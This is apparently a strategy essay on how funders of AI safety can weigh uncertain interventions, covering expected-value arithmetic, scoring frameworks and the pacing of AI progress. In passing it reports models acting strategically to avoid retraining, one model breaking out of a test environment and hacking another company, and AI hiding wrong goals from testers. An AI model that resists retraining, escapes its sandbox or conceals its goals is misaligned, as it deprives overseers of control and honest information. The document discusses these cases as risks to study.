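Bostrom's advice to prefer robustly positive work seems natural given so much disagreement, but one critic in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 29* compared it to ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds over gambles with unknown ones. Suppose one grant will certainly add one percentage point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and another will either add five points or subtract one, and our best guess is that the two outcomes are equally likely. The second grant has an expected gain of two points, so a funder who always chose the first kind would do half as much good on average.

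The same reader also offered a defence that Bostrom had not made but that they thought plausible. If we tend to overestimate the benefits of our projects and underestimate the harms, we will overrate projects that have both large benefits and large harms. Suppose people usually notice only half the harm a project will do. One proposal has an estimated benefit of 3 points and an estimated harm of 2, and another has 1.2 and 0.1. Their estimated net benefits are almost equal, at +1 and +1.1. Doubling the harms changes these to −1 and +1, so the first proposal would do more harm than good.

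Random error matters too, even without any bias towards optimism. A funder who picks the best-looking of many proposals will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what is typical for such proposals, and pulls harder if the estimate is unreliable. Suppose the true effects of proposals average zero with a standard deviation *τ*, and an estimate *x* has an error with standard deviation *σ*. If both follow the normal distribution, the best guess at the true effect is

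*x* × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

With *τ* = 2, an estimate of 4 points with an error of 4 shrinks to 0.8, while an estimate of 2 points with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.6. The second proposal's expected benefit is therefore twice the first's, even though its original estimate was half as large.

Errors about AI risk may be large. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked the question. Specialists may do better, but Grace and colleagues found that wording also affected AI researchers' forecasts.

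The critics are right that funders who have corrected their estimates don't need a separate rule favouring robust work. Since few funders make that correction, preferring robust work is a reasonable shortcut, but it is a mistake to reject everything that could do harm in some scenario. Even Bostrom's favourites would fail that test, because some of the people who learn about AI through a safety programme will go on to make AI more powerful. A proposal with a very high but uncertain estimate should also win sometimes. In the example above, an estimate of 10 points with an error of 4 shrinks to 2, which is still more than 1.6.

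### Crucial considerations and cluelessness

A funder can weigh all the known arguments correctly and still be wrong because nobody has thought of the argument that matters most. Bostrom's crucial considerations include arguments of this kind. Suppose a funder is 90% sure, on the known arguments, that raising a variable is good, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an undiscovered consideration reverses the sign. The chance that raising it is good is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A second 20% chance of reversal lowers it to 64%.

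As long as each unknown consideration is more likely to leave the sign alone than to reverse it, the probability stays above 50%. The funder then has no reason to push the other way. But if a mistake would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the break-even point is 67%, and the second consideration is enough to make the push a bad bet. (A funder whose 90% already allowed for unknown arguments should not subtract anything more.)

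Another member of the reading group pointed out that looking for crucial considerations is awkward, because they contradict things we feel certain about. We should therefore seek out other opinions on the matters where we are most confident, and they asked how to do this without studying every crackpot theory. A funder can at least limit the search to beliefs that would reverse a decision if they were false. For example, the security engineers' funder might look for the best argument that stolen weights would make the world safer, but needn't reconsider how chips work.

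Almost everything we do has consequences that we can't foresee. A person's choice of route to work may change who meets whom, and so which people are ever born. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves thinks that we can ignore consequences like these when we have no more reason to expect good ones from one route than from the other, because the possibilities cancel out. She is more worried about cases where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, which is the situation with most disputed variables in AI.

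It may be wrong to give *q* a single value in such a case. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), a paper on probability in cosmology, describes the philosopher James Joyce's view that our beliefs should be no more definite than our evidence. Joyce represented beliefs by a family of probability functions. Suppose the evidence about the briefings supports any *q* from 40% to 80%, and the possible gain and loss are one point each. The expected effect then ranges from −0.2 to +0.6 points. One common rule for such cases permits any option unless some alternative is better according to every function in the family. Under this rule the funder may pay for the briefings or keep the money, because neither option is better across the whole range of *q*.

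One reply is that the funder has to do something, and will act as if *q* had some value even if they never write it down. Writing it down is better, because other people can then criticise it. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't show that the chosen number has any support.

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) replies more generally to worries about unknown consequences, drawing on the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. It argues that we aren't totally ignorant, and that trying to help people is generally more likely to do good than trying to harm them. That seems right for a choice between feeding someone and robbing them. The argument is less useful for AI policy, where the people who want AI sooner and the people who want it later are both trying to help.

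The funder can also look for an option that does well under every probability function in the family. Suppose a grant to the security engineers has an expected effect of between +0.1 and +0.3 points, depending on the function. The grant is then better than keeping the money under every function, so the rule no longer permits the funder to do nothing. The rule still permits the briefings, which might do more good than the security work. But robustness has a role here that it lacks when every probability is a single number, because the robust option rules out doing nothing.

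### Acting alone on a disputed sign

If several people can each take an action without the others' consent, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose ten research groups each discover a cheap way to strip the safety training from open models, and publishing it would do more harm than good, even though it might alarm regulators into acting. If each group independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, even if every group is careful.

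If the groups agreed to publish only when at least six of them were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 7,000. In reality they would read the same blogs and consult the same people, so they would tend to make the same errors and a vote would help less. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to conformity, for instance by discussing the decision with the others or doing what the group as a whole would choose.

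The same arithmetic applies to good projects that anyone can block. If ten officials must all approve a useful safety test, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the test has a 65% chance of being blocked. Routinely deferring to the most worried person would therefore stop harmful projects but also block useful ones.

Of the funder's three proposals, the briefings are the most exposed to the curse, because one funder can start them alone and nobody can undo them once legislators have learned that AI is powerful. A law that delays AI, by contrast, needs the support of many legislators, and companies will let the security engineers in only if they see some benefit.

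A funder who hears that others have turned the briefings down should therefore ask why. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and each funder independently judges them correctly 80% of the time. If this funder likes the proposal and three others thought it harmful, the odds that it is good are 4 × (1/4)³, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If the others had run out of money, their refusals are not evidence about whether the proposal is good or harmful.

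## Combining the three answers into a choice

To rank variables, a funder multiplies how far they can move each one by the expected effect per unit of change. If getting the direction wrong does as much harm as getting it right does good, the expected effect is the size of the effect times (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the probability that the funder has the direction right.

The figures below are illustrative. A good outcome here means avoiding catastrophe, and the effects are in percentage points.

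| | Movement | Effect per unit, either way | Confidence about direction | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable A | 1 unit | 0.3 points | 60% | 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points |
| Variable B | 1 unit | 0.1 points | 95% | 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 points |

B is worth 50% more than A, even though a unit of A matters three times as much as a unit of B. If the funder were 95% sure about both directions, A would be worth 0.27 points, much more than B.

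### When the ranking flips

A overtakes B if any one of these things changes and the rest of the table stays the same:

- Confidence about A's direction rises above 65%.
- Confidence about B's direction falls below 80%.
- The push moves A by more than 1.5 units, or each unit of A is worth more than 0.45 points.
- Pushing A the wrong way costs less than 0.225 points a unit, instead of 0.3.

Five more points of confidence about A would produce a tie, and few people can tell whether they are 60% or 65% sure of something. The product is very sensitive to *q* near even odds, so one more point of confidence raises A's expected gain by 10% but B's by only about 2%. A funder with an hour to spare should therefore use it to study which direction to push A.

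### Why adding up scores misleads

Adding up marks out of ten for each criterion, as many people would, can lead a funder to choose the worse variable. Suppose one variable gets 10 for movement, 10 for sensitivity and 0 for direction, because the evidence about direction is evenly balanced. Another gets 6 for each. The first totals 20 and the second 18, so the funder would choose the first, even though its expected gain is zero.

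Marks like these also usually come from an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without fixing the distances between them. A mark of 8 for sensitivity might mean twice the effect of a 4 or a hundred times the effect, and the total has no definite meaning unless somebody decides which. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises a critique by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on risk management, who considers many common scoring techniques flawed, though they are popular because they are easy to use.

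Adding the marks is valid if they are logarithms, because log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, scores global problems this way in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Two extra points on any factor mean ten times as much of it, so adding points multiplies the underlying quantities.

Uncertainty about direction is hard to express on a logarithmic scale. The factor (2*q* − 1) lowers a variable's score by 0.1 points at 95% confidence, 1.4 points at 60% and 3.4 points at 51%. At 50% the factor is zero and below 50% it is negative, so it has no logarithm. Someone who likes logarithmic scores can use them for movement and sensitivity, but should convert the total back into an ordinary number before multiplying by (2*q* − 1).

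On its scale, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when their totals differ by at least four points, which is a factor of a hundred. It treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call. Estimates this rough are useful for eliminating bad options, but not for choosing between good ones. B leads A by about a third of a point, so the funder might reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as which team is better.

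### What the product leaves out

The funder has to divide each push's expected effect by its cost. If the push on A costs $6 million and the push on B costs $10 million, A yields 0.010 points per million dollars and B yields 0.009, so A is now slightly ahead. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (Muehlhauser, 2020) shows how doubt about the direction of a grant's effect lowers its value for money. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. A foundation that funds anything under $40,000 per unit would make this grant only if it carried no risk of harm.

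Muehlhauser found such doubts more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other work, such as grants to alignment researchers. The foundation accepts that most of its grants may fail, because a few big successes can make up for the rest. As the example shows, it can tolerate many more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do harm.

The product gives the value of one push of a given size. A second push of the same size will usually achieve less, because people take the best opportunities first.

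**Side effects.** A push on one variable usually moves others. A grant to secure one developer's model weights might hire engineers away from another developer, for example. The full value of the push is the sum, over every variable it moves, of movement times expected effect per unit. Suppose the push on B also moves a third variable by 0.2 units, that each unit of this variable is worth 0.5 points, and that the funder is 80% sure the movement is harmful. The side effect costs 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 points. B's expected gain falls from 0.09 to 0.03, half of A's. (Effects that follow from the change in B itself are already in its sensitivity.)

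Safety research can make AI more capable, which is its best-known side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a capabilities externality. One of their examples is training a model to satisfy users' preferences, which some people regard as safety work. Because users prefer more capable models, this training can simply make the model more capable. They advise researchers to measure how much any new method improves the safety goal and how much it improves general ability. In image recognition, for instance, more accurate models also tend to be better at anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in their training. A method that improves detection only by raising accuracy makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that detection can also improve with little change in accuracy.

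They think greater capability has mixed effects on safety, and recommend that cautious researchers keep their work's side effects on capability close to zero. This approach is useful whenever people disagree about which direction of a side effect is good, because a funder whose work hardly changes the disputed variable doesn't need to know the answer.

**Correlation between the factors.** Multiplying average movement by average sensitivity goes wrong if the two vary together. Suppose a testing law would move its variable by two units if the public is worried about AI, and not at all if the public is calm. Developers facing a worried public are already careful, so a unit is then worth nothing. When the public is calm, a unit is worth 0.2 points. If the two situations are equally likely, the average movement is one unit and the average sensitivity is 0.1 points, which suggests a gain of 0.1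 points. But the law achieves nothing in either situation. In general,

average of (*d* × *s*) = average *d* × average *s* + the covariance of *d* and *s*,

and the covariance here is −0.1. It is safer to multiply within each scenario and then average the results. Sometimes this raises the estimate, for instance if a crisis makes laws easier to pass at the moment when they matter most.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

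Effective altruists usually compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", defines the factors so that they multiply to the good that an extra dollar does:

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three terms: (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

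The middle terms cancel, so tractability times neglectedness is the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves. This corresponds to movement per unit of effort, and importance corresponds to the size of the sensitivity. The framework therefore covers two of the three criteria, and it splits one of them, movability, into tractability and neglectedness.

That split is convenient because anyone can look up how much money a problem already receives, but the two parts aren't independent. A reader's comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that would cost a billion dollars to create. If the project has ten million dollars, doubling its funding supplies about 1% of what is still needed. If it has a hundred million, doubling supplies about 11%. The better-funded project looks roughly ten times more tractable and ten times less neglected,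 but an extra dollar buys the same share of the drug in both cases. Someone who updated the neglectedness score but not the tractability score would misjudge the value of that dollar by a factor of ten.

The word "problem" implies a direction. A problem is by definition bad and solving it is good, so nobody has to ask whether malaria should go up or down. To apply the framework to the number of frontier developers, someone has to restate it as "too many developers" or "too few", which assumes the answer. The choice of measure can also imply a direction. 80,000 Hours offers economic growth as one measure of importance, but notes that some people think growth is not good at all, because of side effects such as the faster invention of dangerous technologies.

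Two published tables apply the framework to AI safety. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, rated twelve research problems with one to three dots on each factor, and Hendrycks and Mazeika rated a revised list of twelve the following year. These are four of the 2022 ratings, with sums and products added:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Sum | Product |
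|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to defend computers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Using AI to improve leaders' judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Getting AI systems to cooperate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings rough and do not combine them. If they were combined, the ranking would depend on how much each dot counts. If each extra dot means ten times as much, a problem's dots should be added, and the last three problems tie. If two dots mean twice as much as one, the dots should be multiplied, and cooperation comes last. The definitions don't determine which scale is correct. In the 2021 paper, three dots for importance mean that progress directly reduces risks from "more plausible permanent catastrophes", and two dots mean the same without "more plausible".

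Neither table has a column for direction. Importance is the amount of risk that progress would reduce, so the tables cannot show that solving a problem might increase risk. Doubts about direction appear in the text instead. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe work on leaders' judgement as tentative, because it would be less useful for safety if it unavoidably made AI more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that leaders might rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool, or take more risks because of it. For computer defence, Hendrycks and Mazeika address the problem by defining the area to include threat-detection tools and exclude automated break-in tests. This is a sensible way to make the direction clearer, but a reader who saw only the dots in the table would not know that the high rating applies to this narrow definition.

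### Studying a variable before pushing it

A variable with a large effect and a doubtful direction may be a poor thing to push and an excellent thing to study. If each unit gains or loses *a*, a funder who is free to push either way and acts on their best guess expects *a*(2*q* − 1). If they first learned the direction for certain, they would gain *a* every time. Learning the direction is therefore worth

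*a* − *a*(2*q* − 1) = 2(1 − *q*)*a*

per unit of movement. This is 0.8*a* at 60% confidence and 0.1*a* at 95%. For variable A it comes to 0.24 points, four times what pushing A is worth today, and for variable B to 0.01 points.

Without knowing which way to push A, a funder who can fund only one push would choose B and expect to gain 0.09 points. Knowing A's direction would let them gain 0.3 points from A, which is 0.21 more than B. The improvement is smaller if they can push A only one way, as a group founded to campaign for a law can't easily campaign against it. They would then have a 60% chance of gaining 0.3 points from A and a 40% chance of falling back on B, for an average of 0.216 points, which is 0.126 more than B.

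Real studies are not certain to be right. If a study of A has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, whatever the truth is, following it yields 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points, twice what B offers. A study that is right 60% of the time raises the expected gain only from 0.09 points to about 0.10. One that is right 55% of the time would not help this funder, because even if it supported their best guess about A, their confidence would stay just under 65% and they would still choose B. Before paying for research, a funder should therefore ask which results would change the decision and how likely those results are. Karnofsky has difficulty imagining any experiment that would change his view of alignment, which suggests that for some questions no such study may be available.

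The value of learning a direction grows with *a*, so it is greatest for the variables with the largest effects. Effective altruists often argue that the best interventions do vastly more good than average ones. *Counterproductive altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea 2020) replies that the same arguments can also support a "heavy tail" of interventions that do vast harm. If this is right, a funder who selects for large effects will find both extremely good and extremely harmful interventions, and will need to check the direction to tell which are best.

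### Research and capacity first, or action now

In 2020 Muehlhauser could not tell whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by shifting AI development to states with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure about faster AI progress, which would leave less time to prepare, but the faster economic growth it brought might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources. When the direction of so many large effects is unknown, the formula favours research into strategy and building the capacity to act on its findings.

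Muehlhauser's historical example is the Nunn–Lugar Act. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. The researcher Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. The foundations had only to fund experts and a report. But Muehlhauser chose the case because it succeeded, and it was fairly clear which outcome to aim for, since hardly anyone wanted Soviet warheads to go missing. The case is good evidence for having experts ready but weak evidence for postponing action.

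Hendrycks and colleagues argue against delay. They cite a report for the American Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The designers of the internet gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. The 75% figure comes from a 1984 study of aircraft, which keep the same basic design for decades. AI developers replace their models much more often, so an early mistake in one model is probably easier to undo, though early mistakes in a company's habits or a country's laws may not be.

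They also point out that safety ideas need time to be tested by critics. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and years passed before anyone found the flaw. This is a reason to start technical work early. It is also a reason to start strategy research early, because an argument about which direction is good may contain a mistake just as hard to spot.

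We can set a rough limit on how long to wait. Suppose research uses a fraction *f* of the available time or money, and pushing with the rest has 1 − *f* of the original effect. Learning A's direction for certain beats pushing B immediately if 0.3 × (1 − *f*) is more than 0.09, so the research can use up to 70% of the resources. With the study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 50%. Checking B's direction first is worth it only if it uses less than 10%. The limits are lower if an opportunity might disappear, as with a bill that will be voted on only once.

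A funder with enough staff can split its budget between research and action. It can push B now, because it's already clear enough which way to push it, while someone studies A.

### Spreading effort over several variables

Diminishing returns are the main reason to split money between variables. If every dollar achieved as much as the one before, a funder who wanted to maximise expected value should spend everything on the variable with the highest gain per dollar. 80,000 Hours thinks returns to work on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of total spending achieves about the same amount. Suppose each doubling is worth 0.06 points for A and 0.09 points for B. An extra dollar then achieves an amount proportional to 0.06 divided by the total already spent on A, or 0.09 divided by the total already spent on B. The best allocation makes these equal, so total spending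 on A and B should be in the ratio 2 to 3.

The total includes other people's money. If others spend ten million dollars on each variable and the funder has ten million more, the funder should give two million to A and eight million to B, bringing the totals to 12 million and 18 million. If others already spend five million on A and 30 million on B, the funder should give everything to A, even though a doubling of B is worth more.

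People who do this calculation separately may all reach the same answer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the whole community follows the same ratings, neglected problems will suddenly become overcrowded. For example, if five funders each saw the gap in A's funding and gave it $10 million, A would have $55 million and B $30 million, far from the best ratio. 80,000 Hours recommends that a group agree on the ideal allocation, work out which way the current one should shift, and let members do what they are best at relative to the others. A single funder may only need to call the other four.

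People often justify spreading effort by comparing safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. Hendrycks and colleagues use this comparison to argue for several kinds of safety research. It is a good argument for having several layers, but not for funding them equally. Suppose two independent layers each fail 40% of the time, so both fail 16% of the time, and a grant can cut their failure rates by 20 percentage points in total. Spending it all on one layer lowers the combined failure rate to 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. Splitting it evenly gives 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. An even split becomes better only if returns diminish, so that each layer gets harder to improve as it gets stronger.

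Small grants can also help funders learn how hard a variable is to influence. A problem that nobody has worked on may be easier than it looks, so it can make sense to put a little money into an uncertain variable even when the best estimate is that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### When to look again

The easiest time to decide what would change a choice is when making it, since the funder has just worked out where the ranking flips. Someone who chose B over A could write down four reasons to repeat the calculation:

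- New evidence takes their confidence about A above 65%, or their confidence about B below 80%.
- The baseline changes, for example because a government starts paying for the work on B.
- The push has moved B close to the point beyond which further movement might do harm.
- A side effect turns out to be larger than they assumed.

A fixed date also helps, because conditions can change gradually without any single event that seems worth a meeting. Even expert ratings go out of date quickly. Between the 2021 and 2022 tables, anomaly detection lost a dot for tractability, and resistance to deliberate attacks on AI models gained one for importance.

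Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has revised its choice. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that when the foundation entered the field in 2015, there were few obvious ways to improve outcomes, so it funded academic research, new institutions and training. By 2025, AI had advanced rapidly, more experts agreed about the worst risks, and experiments had shown models behaving strategically to avoid being retrained. AI had also become important to governments, and opponents of many safety efforts were well funded. In this report's terms, there was less time left and better evidence about which safeguards help, but some policies had probably become harder to influence.

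The foundation still funds talent and institutions, now alongside work on safeguards and on making AI capabilities visible to outsiders. Muehlhauser had been unsure whether tighter regulation would help or harm, but five years later Berger and Oehlsen count proposals like California's SB 53 among the valuable examples of this work. They remain sceptical of rules that do little about the worst risks, so the foundation has become more confident about one part of regulation, which it now treats separately, rather than about regulation as a whole.

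## Applying the tests to the timing and speed of AI progress

Judging the parts of a topic separately also helps with the two variables people argue about most, the timeline to powerful AI and the speed of takeoff.

A change that improves either the timeline or the takeoff speed can worsen the other. Suppose AI would match human researchers in January 2029 and far exceed them in January 2030. A law that postponed both dates by a year would lengthen the timeline without slowing the takeoff, while one that postponed only the second date by a year would double the length of the takeoff. A badly designed law might postpone the first date by a year and the second by six months, which would give people half as much time to react between the two.

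### The case for more time

Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers may lose control of the next generation if they build it before that work is done. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this remains true when AI systems do most of the safety research, because they need time too. He complains that people who oppose any slowdown, but admit that humanity might need one to survive, are in effect planning to die if it does.

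People disagree about how much time is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argued that three months would be far too little. A clever system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so tests would not reveal the failure. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also slow training. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a huge number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

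AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives some example figures. If 18 months would normally pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything, a full-speed takeoff might carry a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. A well-run American system of risk limits might cut that to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. The 35-point difference suggests very high sensitivity, but the extra time can't account for all of the reduction, since the same limits would also push companies towards safer designs and better monitoring.

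When Grace wrote in 2022, people who feared extinction from AI mostly dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Grace's first guess was that some slowdown was probably worth trying. Grace found it odd that people willing to try building a perfectly good superintelligence thought persuading others not to build a bad one was too ambitious. Steven Byrnes had objected that regulation would fail because almost everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that trying would antagonize AI researchers. Grace replied that the median researcher in surveys already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, so many researchers might welcome caution.

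Later events support Grace on this point. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories asked only for the option to slow down, though, and some might oppose using it.

### What a delay costs

Other dangers, such as war and the misuse of weaker AI, continue during a delay, which limits how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose these dangers add 0.2 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year, and powerful AI would remove them. Suppose also that the first year of delay cuts the risk from AI by 1 point, the second by 0.5, the third by 0.25 and the fourth by 0.125. The best delay is then three years, because the fourth year would add more risk than it removes. Over those three years, the risk from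 AI falls by 1.75 points and the other dangers add 0.6. Someone who thinks the other dangers add 2 points a year should want no delay, even if they accept every other number.

A delay also gives less careful developers a chance to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China carried on, a slowdown by America alone could therefore last about a year before China took the lead.

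Going slower might even lengthen America's lead over China. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to build a superhuman system, China may steal it almost at once. A year spent on security could leave China further behind when such systems exist. This depends on companies using the time well and on China having less success with its own research than it has had with copying.

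Postponed benefits also matter to anyone who wants more from the future than survival. Grace notes that a later arrival might be fine for future generations, but people alive today could die just before AI made much longer lives possible. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would postpone the benefits indefinitely. On this account, AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

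Companies could still earn money during a pause in research. Under AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, companies would spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing models. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about twenty years. But if wolajacy is right about investors, a government that wanted a one-year pause might get a ten-year one, so it should estimate the effects of the longer pause.

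### Spare computing power

Chips that factories make during a pause can drive very rapid progress when the pause ends. People call this unused capacity an *overhang*.

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for building powerful AI early. He thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. If powerful AI arrived while there was little spare computing power, developers could not suddenly scale it up, so people would have longer to learn from it and adapt. He also expected coordination to be easier if AI came sooner.

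The argument is weaker if moving fast also increases the supply of chips. An impressive new model attracts money for chip factories and data centres, so a company that hurries to get ahead of the overhang may help to create it. Stein-Perlman, writing the same year, agreed that having more capable models to study would be good if it didn't bring the dangerous ones closer, but thought it generally does.

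OpenAI has become more cautious. In August 2026 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

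An overhang doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful. Imagine that the final stretch before superintelligence would take 12 months with today's chips, but only 4 months with the chips available after a two-year pause. The pause gains 24 months early on and loses 8 months near the end. It is worth having if a late month is worth less than three times as much as an early one. In general,

break-even value of a late month, in early months = early months gained / late months lost.

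Larsen and colleagues, who raised this worry about a perplexity limit, argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies have to move chips from research to serving customers, they can later move them back. Larsen and colleagues conclude that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained. There may be no sudden jump if the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

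### Preparing for a fast takeoff while trying to prevent one

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public would see the danger coming, and might support perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. More companies would have time to build comparable systems, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it had been, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether that would be good overall.

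They concluded that people who can influence the speed of takeoff should try to make it slow, but that safety researchers should prepare for a fast one. If a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much safety work, and each doubling of the total achieves the same amount, then an hour of work done now is worth a hundred times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. A researcher should then prepare for a fast takeoff unless it is less than about 1% likely. Someone choosing a policy can't reason that way, because the policy may change which takeoff happens.

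A reader asked whether this depended on how likely each kind of takeoff was to go well. Under the *p*(1 − *p*) rule, it does. If a fast takeoff had a 1% chance of going well and a slow one had a 50% chance, the hundredfold advantage would shrink to about fourfold. Someone replied in the comments that some adjustment was needed, but expected it to be modest because no argument about the difficulty of the problem seemed robust enough to justify such confident odds.

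One of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples shows how a preference about speed can reverse other preferences. AI that closely imitates the brain would be hard to understand, so safety researchers had argued against building it. But a system that nobody understands may also improve itself more slowly, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps favour brain-like AI.

Their estimate of how much extra help a slow takeoff would bring now looks somewhat high, though it would still bring more than a fast one. Much of the concern they expected to spread during takeoff has already spread, so a fast takeoff beginning today would start with far more safety work than they had in mind.

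### Why late months may be worth more

Stein-Perlman thought in 2023 that slower progress would reduce the risk, all else equal. He thought extra time was most valuable when researchers have almost-dangerous models to study. The AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that those models can help with the research and that going too fast is most dangerous at that stage.

Many simple policies add time at the wrong stage of AI development. Limiting AI research to a fixed share of a company's computing power, for example, adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project also considers a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only after at least nine months had passed since it finished training. Compared with the fixed share, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later. It would also have little effect if AI did not speed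 up research much, so people who doubt a fast takeoff is possible have less reason to oppose it.

There are still some good arguments for starting early. A government that plans to wait for the critical moment may change its mind, or may still be debating whether the moment has come after it has passed. Early limits also give officials practice and set a precedent. If security is poor, spending more time with weaker models is safer in one respect, because any model that is stolen will be less capable.

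AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good from about the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict limits would be clearly good today, while others think they would be neutral or only slightly good. All support trying out moderate limits now.

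### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

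Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the next day, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low.

Anthropic's six-week delay can set AI progress back by only a few days because it delayed a training run and not the company's research. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves through better methods as well as more computing power, and researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay. A run that starts in January can use improvements that a run in November would have lacked. Most of the time that is still lost comes from researchers working six more weeks without the new model's help.

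A simplified version of the calculation shows what the estimate implies. Let the delay last *D* days, and let *r* be the speed of research without the new model as a fraction of its speed with it. The schedule then slips by

*D* × (1 − *r*) days.

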